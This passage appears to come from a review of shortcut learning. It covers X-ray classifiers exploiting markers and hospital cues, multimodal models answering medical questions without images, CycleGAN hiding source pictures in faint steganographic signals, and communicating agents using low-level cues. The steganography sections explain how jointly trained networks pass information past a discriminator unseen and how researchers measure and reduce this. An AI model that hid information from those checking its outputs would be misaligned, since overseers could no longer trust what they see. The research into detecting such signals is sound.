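Here x is the X-ray, x′ is a reference image drawn at random from the COVID-negative training images, and f is the network's output. The method calculates the derivative at random points on the straight line between x′ and x. If the network were a weighted sum of the pixels, φᵢ would equal the pixel's weight times the difference between its value and its average value in the reference images. A pixel therefore stands out on the map if its value differs from those in the references and the output is sensitive to it.

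The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left–right markers, arrows from published figures, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. As a second check, the researchers trained a CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert one kind of picture into another, to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The CycleGAN changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders.

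The best evidence came from editing the images. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray lowered the network's log-odds of COVID-19 for the positive image from 10.00 to 4.37. It raised them for the negative image from −13.86 to −0.01, which is a change in odds from about one in a million to roughly even. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Repeating the experiment on a random sample of images confirmed that the network used the markers throughout the dataset.

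An earlier case shows why attribution maps need this kind of follow-up. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard photograph collection. Its attribution maps often highlighted the lower-left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it identified the car as a horse. These edits established that the tag affected the classifier's answer, whereas the maps had only suggested where to look.

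Only a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so a map of any of the others could not have revealed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore also developed a way to group the maps of a whole dataset by similarity, which makes recurring patterns stand out. Many COVID-19 studies published only one to three maps and reported no shortcuts. One of these studies presented three maps for COVID-Net, a new network designed for the disease. DeGrave trained the same design on similar data and found the usual large drop in performance on images from outside sources.

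Maps also show where a network is sensitive but not what it detects there. A highlighted lung may contain signs of infection or the texture that a particular scanner produces. Cues spread across the whole image, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, may not stand out.

### Attempts to remove the shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues tried removing the text markers by cropping every image to its central 75% and retraining the networks. Performance on outside data did not improve, probably because the networks switched to other cues. This fits with Zech and colleagues' finding that most regions of an X-ray are each enough to identify the hospital. Random flips and rotations during training made no significant difference either.

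Better-matched data helped more. DeGrave and colleagues built a third dataset in which positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the second dataset, but the AUC on outside data rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The maps showed more attention to the lungs, but still some to suspicious regions. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* similarly reports that networks could use sharpness and contrast to tell positive from negative images in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This result does not cover cues other than sharpness and contrast.

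Training on more hospitals has mixed effects. A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) at outside hospitals, and that training on several centres helped. In the pneumonia study, the network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than either single-hospital network, although the margins of error overlapped. But when the pooled hospitals have different disease rates, a model can improve its predictions by recognising the hospital. Designers can make this shortcut less useful by balancing the rates, as Zech and colleagues did in their experiment, but this means discarding data.

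Another approach is to remove unwanted information from the network's internal representation. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the hospital or patient group from that representation, and the first learns to make those predictions fail. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work when all positive images come from one source, because removing every trace of the source would also remove everything that distinguishes positive images from negative ones.

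Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether such corrections still work when a model moves to another hospital. They studied demographic shortcuts, such as using signs of a patient's age or race to predict disease, and trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital. For most diseases, they measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of missed cases. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30% between age groups. Several correction methods nearly closed the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall accuracy.

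The researchers then tested the models on five other X-ray collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness often did not carry over. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more they tended only weakly to be fairer. For example, a model trained in California wrongly classified sick men and women as healthy at nearly equal rates at its own hospital, but in Boston that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men.

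Choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston was therefore a poor way to find one that would be fair elsewhere. Models whose representations contained the least information about demographic group were fairer there on average, and adversarial training produced the smallest gaps of the methods tested, so a correction can transfer. The study did not test corrections for hospital shortcuts, which could behave differently.

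### When site or demographic information is legitimate

Doctors consider who a patient is and where, and a model can be right to do the same. Suppose an X-ray shows a pattern that is five times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, the odds before seeing the image are 0.52. Multiplying by five gives 2.6, or a probability of 72%. At the NIH rate of 1.2%, the same calculation gives about 6%. A model that ignored this difference would be badly miscalibrated in at least one of the hospitals.

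Yang and colleagues make a similar point about demographics. Sex is a direct cause of differences in breast cancer risk, so a model should rely on it in proportion to its real effect. Race may be related to disease only indirectly, for instance through income, and that relationship can change between places and over time. Yang and colleagues let those who deploy the model decide whether to use such proxies.

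Whether a cue is legitimate depends partly on when it appears. Doctors insert a chest tube to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that detects the tube has found evidence of a diagnosis someone has already made. As Zech and colleagues note, such a model could miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who still need the diagnosis. It might nevertheless pass a test at an outside hospital, because doctors there use chest tubes too.

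It also matters whether the relationship will hold where the model is used. Part of Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate came from looser labelling, and that part does not reflect real disease, even at Mount Sinai. Doctors may also already know the information. If a model raises a patient's score because the image came from an inpatient ward, and the doctor raises their own estimate of the risk for the same reason, the ward is counted twice. Designers who want to use the local disease rate can enter it separately, where staff can see and update it. They can also test the image model on patients from the same ward.

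Tests at outside hospitals cannot by themselves show whether a network relies on signs of disease. In both COVID-19 datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had the disease, and networks could identify sex from X-rays almost perfectly, even on outside images. Some of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore have come from recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19, though they inferred this share rather than measuring it directly.

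### Medical foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on varied images for others to adapt to particular tasks. These models still carry information about each image's source. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) confirmed that the underlying problem persists in four widely used public X-ray collections. A classifier identified an image's collection with near-perfect accuracy, and disease classifiers of seven designs did substantially worse on collections they had not trained on.

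*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) examined 18 public models. A simple linear classifier using the models' representations of chest X-rays identified which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner with 85.7% accuracy, and which of 37 institutions the image came from with 46.6% accuracy. The study also measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which X-rays were similar. The source dataset alone explained 48% of the variation in this agreement from image to image, while 14 medical findings together explained 10%.

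As with camera traces, such information need not affect the output, so *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) uses separate measures for how well a classifier can identify the scanner and how well the diagnosis transfers to a new scanner. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that site could be recovered from brain-scan models even before training, so finding it in a trained model does not show that the model learned to detect it. The paper also notes that a common correction, which gives each site's measurements the same average and spread, can leave the site identifiable.

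### Answers without an image

Unlike the earlier classifiers, multimodal language models accept text as well as images, so they may find the answer in the question's wording, the list of possible answers or a memorised copy of the test. Researchers check for this by withholding the image.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on medical cases from two journals. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and from 86.6% to 82.9% on cases from *JAMA*. These results alone do not show a shortcut, because a doctor could also answer some of the questions from the symptoms described in the text. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged to require the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o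 scored 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which is the better response even though the benchmark counts it as wrong.

Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should have made them easier to eliminate. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy instead fell to 20.0% when all four were replaced, which suggests that it had used familiar combinations of options. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, so it could also use visual evidence.

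*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models from late 2025 often described images that nobody had given them, including detailed signs of disease. Across six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the researchers withheld the images. That figure includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

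Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which could not process images, on about 573,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions evidently contained patterns that predicted the answers, and training on questions from the same source was enough for the model to learn them.

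Asking a model to guess can understate how much it can get from the text alone. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without telling it. Benchmark designers often ask for such guesses to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This removed 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But the method also removes good questions by chance. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time, even if the text contained no clues. The method also keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, which helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what was left of a microscopy benchmark, below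 the 20% expected from guessing.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that giving the same answer with and without an image is only a proxy for ignoring the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used an intervention test instead. They kept a yes-or-no question about a finding fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. An ideal reader would change its answer if the two patients differed on that finding and keep it otherwise. The table shows how often each system changed an initially correct answer, and its overall accuracy on 2,548 questions.

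| System | Changed, same status | Changed, opposite status | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 47.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 0% | 0% | 55.3% |

The first three systems used the image, but when the right answer reversed, they repeated about half of the answers they had previously got right. Some of this was probably ordinary inaccuracy, since a system that examines every X-ray but often misreads it would also fail to change some answers. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both conditions, so they did not follow the finding. LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Both scored below the text-only system. The text-only system reached 91.8% on a group of questions where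 the finding was always present, but answering yes every time would have scored 100% on that group.

Lotfinia and colleagues gave 200 balanced cases to two radiologists, who scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. When the researchers removed the X-ray, Gemma declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present. Mistral kept 86% of its correct answers, nearly always by answering no.

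## An image translator that hid the original picture in its output

In the lens and hospital cases, the revealing information was already in the training images, but training can also create a new route for information. This happened with CycleGAN, which DeGrave and colleagues later used to make negative X-rays look positive. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. It learns to convert one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, without examples that pair a photograph with its map. These pairs are expensive to collect, and for some tasks, like turning horses into zebras, they do not exist.

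### Two generators and a round trip

Let X be a set of photographs and Y a set of maps. A network called a generator, G, turns a photograph x into a map G(x), and a second generator, F, turns a map y into a photograph F(y). Each set also has a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. If D_Y(y) is the probability that the map discriminator gives to y being real, the adversarial loss for G is

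L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y[log D_Y(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))],

where E_y and E_x are averages over the real maps and photographs. Training adjusts D_Y to raise this quantity and G to lower it. F and the photograph discriminator D_X have a matching term.

These terms only make the outputs look real. G could turn every photograph into a convincing map of somewhere else, and the discriminator's scores would not change. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a requirement called cycle consistency. Someone who translates a sentence from English to French and back should end up with the original sentence, and pictures should survive the same round trip:

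L_cyc(G, F) = E_x[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E_y[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁].

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The full loss is

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ·L_cyc,

where λ sets the weight of the round trip. Zhu and colleagues used λ = 10. They expected the cycle term to preserve content, because F should be able to restore a photograph only if the map still shows where its roads and buildings are.

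They also pointed out that the system amounts to two autoencoders, networks that convert an input into an intermediate code and then rebuild the input from that code. In CycleGAN, the code for a photograph is a map, but the loss does not require the information used to rebuild the photograph to be visible to people in the map.

### Details missing from the map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture or text.) One test photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but when the return generator turned this map back into a photograph, all the dots were in the right places. Almost every photograph they tried gave a similar result.

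The researchers amplified the local contrast of the generated maps and found a fine pattern in areas that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way had no such pattern. To check whether the return generator used the pattern, they added random noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, damaged the rebuilt photograph nearly as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction, but smooth noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. The return generator therefore relied mostly on fine variation between pixels and much less on broad shapes, which include nearly everything a person would recognise as the map.

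Chu and colleagues then made two edited copies of a photograph, each with a tree added at a different place in a field. They recorded how each edit changed the generated map and added both changes to the original map. From the result, the return generator produced a photograph with both trees. The code seems to depend on context, though, because the same change added to an unrelated map did not always produce a tree.

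In the most direct test, the researchers took an arbitrary map and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the return generator turned it into a photograph of their choosing. The map looked unchanged, but the output matched the faint signal added to it rather than the place it visibly showed. Because the researchers' optimisation produced this signal, the test shows what the return generator responds to but not what it normally receives from the first generator. However, the cycle loss trains the first generator towards the same goal. As training went on, a weaker signal was enough to produce a convincing photograph, which indicates that training was making the return generator more sensitive.

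*Self Adversarial Attack as an Augmentation Method for Immunohistochemical Stainings* (Vasiljević, Feuerhake and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar signal in pictures of kidney tissue. One stain marks macrophages, a type of immune cell, in brown. A more common stain does not mark them specifically, but CycleGAN could translate a picture from the first stain to the second and back with the brown marks in their original positions. When the researchers added noise to the intermediate picture, the marks moved to other plausible positions while the tissue structure stayed the same. Real pictures of the common stain contain no such signal, so accurate round trips are not evidence that the network can find macrophages in them.

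### Why the loss rewards a hidden signal

Many different photographs correspond to the same map, because maps leave out roof colours, trees and cars. Suppose a roof pixel is black (0) in half of the photographs and white (1) in the other half, and the map shows the same grey for both. Any shade the return generator outputs between black and white gives an average error of 0.5. A more accurate map cannot reduce this error, because real maps do not show roof colour. But if the first generator makes the grey lighter by 0.01 for white roofs, the return generator can learn to detect the difference and reduce the error to zero.

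The discriminator penalises this only if it detects the change of 0.01. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, point out that it is never given a real and a generated map of the same place, which makes such a change hard to detect. Small changes can also hold a whole photograph. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and each can store one bit by being shifted one brightness level or left alone. That gives 24 kilobytes, enough for a good JPEG of the original. Because the two generators train together, the second can learn to decode whatever pattern the first produces.

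As a result, training may penalize a wrong translation very little. In one of Bashkirova and colleagues' examples, CycleGAN turned a frame from a driving game into a map of object types and labelled a car partly as building and partly as tree. The return generator still restored the car perfectly.

### Measuring and reducing the signal

Bashkirova and colleagues developed two measures of how much a network relies on hidden information. One adds noise of increasing strength to the translated picture and adds up the resulting changes in the reconstruction. The other replaces every colour in the translated map with the nearest colour from the palette of real maps, which wipes out faint variations. It then calculates

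RH = average of (‖F(⌊G(x)⌋) − x‖ − ‖F(G(x)) − x‖),

where ⌊·⌋ is the replacement step. A large RH means that the reconstruction gets much worse once only legitimate colours remain.

They also tried two defences. The first adds noise to the translated picture during training, before the model translates it back, so that a faint signal no longer reliably lowers the loss. The second adds a "guess" network, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and learns to tell which is which, while the generators learn to make this difficult. The table compares both with the original CycleGAN, two other translators called UNIT and MUNIT, and pix2pix, which trains on matched pairs. Accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly in each class, averaged across classes.

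| System | Accuracy, driving game | RH, driving game | Accuracy, aerial maps | RH, aerial maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 22.6% | 27.4 | 23.3% | 21.8 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 24.0% | 9.2 | 24.2% | 12.3 |
| CycleGAN with guess network | 23.7% | 11.4 | 24.1% | 7.5 |
| UNIT | 7.5% | 6.4 | 21.2% | 19.6 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 12.6% | 2.5 | 15.3% | 21.4 |
| pix2pix | 40.4% | – | 30.1% | – |

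The defences reduced RH by 44–67%, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point and stayed far below pix2pix's. So most of CycleGAN's labelling errors probably had other causes. UNIT and MUNIT had the lowest RH on the driving game but also the lowest accuracy, so a low RH is not evidence of a good translation.

Both defences have drawbacks. The researchers set the noise level by hand, choosing the lowest at which reconstructions lost details that the translation should discard, such as road texture. This requires knowing those details in advance. The guess network also has to be trained, and the generators still passed road markings through the hidden signal. On the driving game, the researchers also reduced the weights of the cycle terms from 10 to between 1 and 5, which could explain some of the improvement. But on the aerial maps they kept the weights at 10 when they added noise,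 and RH still fell from 21.8 to 12.3.

A third experiment translated pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another doing the same actions. Both sets contain the same amount of information, so the round trip is possible without a hidden signal. CycleGAN was still sensitive to noise, so a mismatch in information is not the only cause of hidden signals. Training with noise reduced its translation error from 32.5 to 22.2.

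### What noise, rounding and compression can do

In ordinary use, pictures go through rounding and often compression. If this happens only after training, it can break the round trip and reveal the hidden signal, as JPEG did for Chu and colleagues, but the generators have already learned their translation. Including the same distortions in training makes a faint signal less useful. It rarely makes one impossible, however. By a standard formula, a signal of strength a under random noise of strength σ can carry up to

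½·log₂(1 + a²/σ²)

bits per value. A signal one tenth as strong as the noise could still carry about 1,400 bits in a 256-by-256 colour picture, enough to record the positions of more than 80 objects. A trained network may not get close to this limit.

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, tested rounding on street scenes. Their first generator, trained partly on human labels, labelled each pixel as road, car and so on. They rounded its output before a second generator used it to reconstruct the image. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 40.2% without the reconstruction step, 39.4% with it, and 45.1% when they also rounded each value to one of four levels. With only two levels, it fell to 7.7%.

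Rounding may have changed the hidden code without removing it, although the researchers took the improvement at four levels as a sign that the signal was gone. Reconstruction quality was 25.4 decibels without rounding, 25.3 with four levels and 24.4 with two, so the return generator could rebuild a photograph almost as well from labels that were nearly useless. The output has 20 values for each pixel. These can hold 40 bits at four levels and 20 bits at two, compared with 24 bits for an ordinary colour pixel.

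### Wrong translations without a hidden signal

*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) used CycleGAN to turn masks showing where cell nuclei should be into artificial microscope pictures, which were used to train a program that finds nuclei. In one extreme case, the generated picture contained a single visible nucleus, but the generator that turns pictures back into masks restored the whole mask almost perfectly. A microscope picture with fewer nuclei looks just as real, so the discriminator was unlikely to penalise the missing ones.

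The researchers removed the highest 50% of frequencies from each generated picture before translating it back into a mask. The restored masks then matched the nuclei visible in the pictures, which suggests that the hidden signal was gone. But the pictures still did not match the original masks, so blocking the signal had not made the first generator draw the right nuclei.

Utz and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each picture with its restored mask instead of the original mask. They trained the nucleus-finding program on these pairs and tested it on real pictures. Under a strict matching criterion, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed nuclei and false detections, rose from 43.3% with the ordinary CycleGAN to 67.4% with the frequency filter. It was 62.4% with a noise-removing network between the generators, an idea from *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (Porav,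 Musat and Newman, 2019). Adding noise averaged 44.5%, with a standard deviation of 36 points over three runs, probably because the noise made training unstable.

Another approach is to give the model a permitted place to put information that the translated picture cannot show. Chu and colleagues had suggested adding a fourth channel to the map. In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system that separates features with no counterpart in the other set of pictures, such as place names on a map, and passes them directly to the return generator. The system also adds noise to the translated picture to disrupt any hidden copy.

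They mainly wanted to stop translators from inventing such features. They trained systems to convert one type of brain scan into another, using source scans that all showed healthy brains and target scans of which 60% showed tumours. When tested on healthy brains, CycleGAN produced 21.9 false tumour pixels per 10,000, compared with 1.1 for StegoGAN. CUT, a translator that uses no cycle loss and so lacks this incentive to hide information, still produced 17.0. StegoGAN's designers acknowledge that deciding which features have no counterpart is subjective, and that users must tune how much the system separates out.

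Mathematically, too, a perfect round trip does not guarantee the intended translation. Suppose the correct translation is g, and the source pictures vary symmetrically around an average μ. The function m(x) = 2μ − x swaps each picture with its reflection through μ and leaves the distribution unchanged. Applying m and then g therefore produces the right distribution of outputs, and the return generator can undo both steps. The adversarial and cycle terms are as low as they would be for g, but almost every picture has the wrong translation. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, 2020) proved that the CycleGAN loss has a whole family of such solutions and showed that networks can learn them in practice.

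### Current translation methods

Many newer translators use diffusion or flow matching, which transform a picture gradually over many small steps, and some still use a cycle loss. *CycleDiff* (2025) applies one to an internal component of the image, because its adversarial loss does not make the translated component resemble the source. This creates an incentive similar to CycleGAN's, but does not show that the system produces a hidden signal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still uses the 2017 map experiments to illustrate the problem.

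The evidence is clearer that newer methods can learn the wrong translation. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) shows both CycleGAN and flow-matching systems turning photographs of faces into cartoons of unrelated people. Matching the overall distribution of cartoons does not determine which cartoon belongs to which face, so this failure can occur without a hidden signal.

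Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, proved that one correctly matched pair can be enough to determine the translation. In the symmetrical example, m leaves only the average picture unchanged, so a matched pair involving any other picture rules m out. The proof also requires each feature of the source to affect only a limited part of the output, and training to favour translations with this property. In their experiments, up to ten pairs usually gave sensible results on 128-by-128 pictures. But the theorem assumes that the correct translation is fully reversible, and turning aerial photographs into maps is not.

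## Communicating agents that ignored what the pictures showed

CycleGAN's two generators developed a private code although communication was not their task. In research on emergent communication, researchers explicitly train two networks, called agents, to communicate using symbols that mean nothing at first. Training rewards both agents when the exchange succeeds, and researchers hope the symbols will come to work like words.

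### The referential game

The standard exercise is the referential game, in which one agent must point out an object to another. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) uses a version in which a sender and a receiver see the same two pictures, but only the sender knows which is the target. The sender emits one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100 symbols. The receiver sees this symbol and the two pictures in random order, then picks a picture. Both agents get a reward of 1 if it is the target and 0 otherwise.

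The pictures were ImageNet photographs of 463 concepts, such as cats, apples and cars, and the two pictures in a pair always showed different concepts. The agents received the output of a late layer of a network already trained to recognise objects, rather than pixels, so information about the object was easy to get. A person would play by naming the object, and the researchers hoped that the agents' symbols would also come to stand for concepts.

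The agents soon played almost perfectly. To see what the symbols meant, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each, and compared the groups with 20 broad categories such as mammals and weapons. In one typical configuration, the sender used 38 symbols, and 41% of concepts belonged to the most common category in their group, 23 percentage points above chance. The researchers took results like this as a sign that the symbols captured general properties of objects.

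A simpler sender used only two symbols and still succeeded 99% of the time, which it could not have done by labelling each target separately. Suppose the symbol depends only on the target and the sender uses K symbols equally often. The distractor (the other picture) would have received the same symbol with probability 1/K, and then the receiver can only guess. The success rate is therefore

1 − 1/(2K),

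which is 75% for two symbols. To reach 99%, the sender must have compared the two pictures, for instance by using one symbol for "the brighter one" and the other for "the darker one".

Lazaridou and colleagues also designed a harder game to encourage the agents to communicate about concepts. The sender and receiver got different photographs of the same two concepts, so details of a particular photograph didn't help. One might get a Chihuahua and the other a Boston terrier, for example. In the configuration above, agreement with the broad categories rose from 41% to 45%, but the margin over chance fell from 23 to 21 percentage points.

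### What the agents' representations had in common

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated both games with the same 463 concepts, running each game from 100 random starting points (seeds). They examined the vectors each agent produced from the pictures. Vectors from two networks can't be compared directly because their dimensions have no common meaning, so they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares which pictures each network represents similarly.

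The invented example below uses two photographs of avocados and one of a telephone. Each number is the similarity between two pictures' vectors, from −1 to 1.

| Pair | Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocado 1 and avocado 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Avocado 1 and telephone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Avocado 2 and telephone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The method ranks the pairs in each column and calculates the correlation between the rankings. The sender and receiver rank the three pairs in the same order, so their correlation is 1. The input's ranking swaps the first and last pairs, so its correlation with either agent's ranking is 0.5. Bouchacourt and Baroni applied this method to 4,610 new photographs, which make more than ten million pairs.

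The researchers expected the agents' representations to preserve the similarities in the input, which already reflected the concepts. In the same-image game, 96 of the 100 seeds learned to communicate (at least 80% success). In those seeds, the sender's and receiver's representations had an average correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four seeds that failed, the sender's representations correlated more strongly with the input, at 0.58.

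Pictures of the same concept became less alike in the sender's representation. Their similarity was 1.94 standard deviations above the average for all pairs in the input, but only 0.57 above it in the sender's representation. The similarity of two avocado photographs fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. If the agents had only stopped registering differences within a concept, because they never had to tell one dog from another, pictures of the same concept should have become more alike.

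### Noise and swapped targets

Bouchacourt and Baroni suspected that the agents were comparing low-level properties that had nothing to do with objects. As an extreme test, they replaced the pictures with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The table gives the success rates for the best seed from each game, where chance is 50%.

| Training game | Same images | Different images | Noise |
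|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents from both games communicated well about inputs that contained no objects at all.

In another test, the researchers gave the sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, changing only which of the two was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. The researchers inferred that the sender was comparing the two inputs and had no stable label for each. The test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sender that labelled each input separately from a vocabulary of 100 symbols would also usually change its symbol. Keeping the target and changing the distractor would distinguish the two explanations. The two-symbol senders are better evidence, since they could not have succeeded without comparing the inputs.

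The different-image game tests whether more realistic variation helps. People use the word "beaver" for animals they have seen on different occasions, so the game shows each agent a different beaver. The variation weakened the shortcut but didn't remove it. Success on noise fell from 95% to 87%, and the sender's correlation with the input rose from 0.33 to 0.40. The game was also much harder to learn, with only 19 successful seeds compared with 96.

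### What success on noise proves

Bouchacourt and Baroni's own table gives reason to doubt their suggestion, based on the noise result, that the agents had extracted no concept-level information. When the agents get different photographs, the photographs share only the concepts and whatever visual properties tend to go with them, such as a typical background. Agents trained that way still succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 72% for agents trained on identical images. After different-image training, pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, were also slightly more alike in the sender's representation than in the input (0.75 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.61).

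A rule based on concepts could even succeed on noise. Suppose one symbol means "the more animal-like of the two". An animal detector gives every input a score, even if the input is random noise. Both agents receive the same random inputs, so if their detectors agree, the receiver will choose correctly.

The noise test therefore shows only that the agents can succeed without objects, not what they use when objects are present. This still undermines the original inference, because a high score in the game is then no evidence that the symbols stand for concepts. The similarity analysis is also limited, because a representation can retain information about concepts even if that information has little effect on the overall similarities.

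### Changing the viewpoint and the distractors

In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) showed the sender only the target, so it could not compare the target with the distractors. The agents learned from the raw pixels of computer-generated scenes, each containing one coloured object, and could send messages of several symbols. With 19 distractors, the sender used 1,068 different messages, which mostly encoded where the object was. With one distractor it used only 13, which had no clear relation to the object's properties, yet success stayed at about 93%.

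The researchers then put the object in a different place in each agent's picture, which made location useless. The number of messages fell to eight, and they mostly described colour. When the researchers also balanced the numbers of colours and shapes, the sender used one message for each of the five colours and ignored shape. Success was about 90%, as the formula above predicts for K = 5. When the agents could no longer use one property, they switched to another that was sufficient for the game. Colour is meaningful to people, but the researchers concluded that the agents' conventions fitted each game too closely to serve as a general language.

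More natural distractors also briefly created a new, unexpected shortcut. In a separate experiment that used lists of attributes instead of pictures, the same researchers chose distractors that often appear with the target in photo captions, such as a sheep with a goat. Early in training, the agents reached up to 40% success, compared with 20% by chance, by guessing among the candidates that fitted the topic.

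In *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not* (Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues, 2019), agents described objects that each had five features to a receiver that had to choose between two objects. The agents succeeded 98.6% of the time, using about 50 symbols for some 1,000 different objects. In each run, the symbols mainly reflected an arbitrary three of the five features.

*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the distractors are random and the receiver can learn any rule, the lowest loss a sender can reach depends only on how often it uses each message, not on which pictures share one. A sender that assigns pictures to messages at random, but evenly, can therefore be optimal. In an experiment with pictures of simple shapes and 40 distractors, agents trained on this game found the target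 62% of the time, compared with 32% for agents trained to reconstruct the picture. But pictures that shared a message varied only 18% less than under random assignment, compared with 48% less for the reconstruction agents.

Using distractors that closely resemble the target may not be enough to make agents develop a more meaningful code. In *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, Keresztury and Bruni (2020) used pictures of several letters or other characters, with distractors in which at least one spatial relation between characters had changed. They also altered the target slightly so that the two agents saw different versions of it. The agents succeeded around 90% of the time, yet a classifier trained on their messages could not recover which characters a picture contained. The researchers concluded that the agents used lower-level properties, although the messages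 could also have encoded the characters in a way the classifier failed to learn.

### Augmentation as a cure

Mihai and Hare (2019) call the unwanted strategy hashing, meaning that the message identifies a picture without describing what it shows. In *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, a receiver had to find the target among 128 small photographs from ten classes. It ranked all the photographs by how well they matched the message. If the message describes the object, other pictures of the same class should rank near the top, at about 7 on average. With hashing, their average rank would be about 60.

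Agents that learned to process the pictures from scratch averaged 54. Adding noise to the sender's picture or rotating it did not help (averages of 57 and 56). When the sender also had to predict how its picture had been rotated, the average improved to 43, but communication success fell from 89% to 69%. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and the paper reports no test on pure noise.

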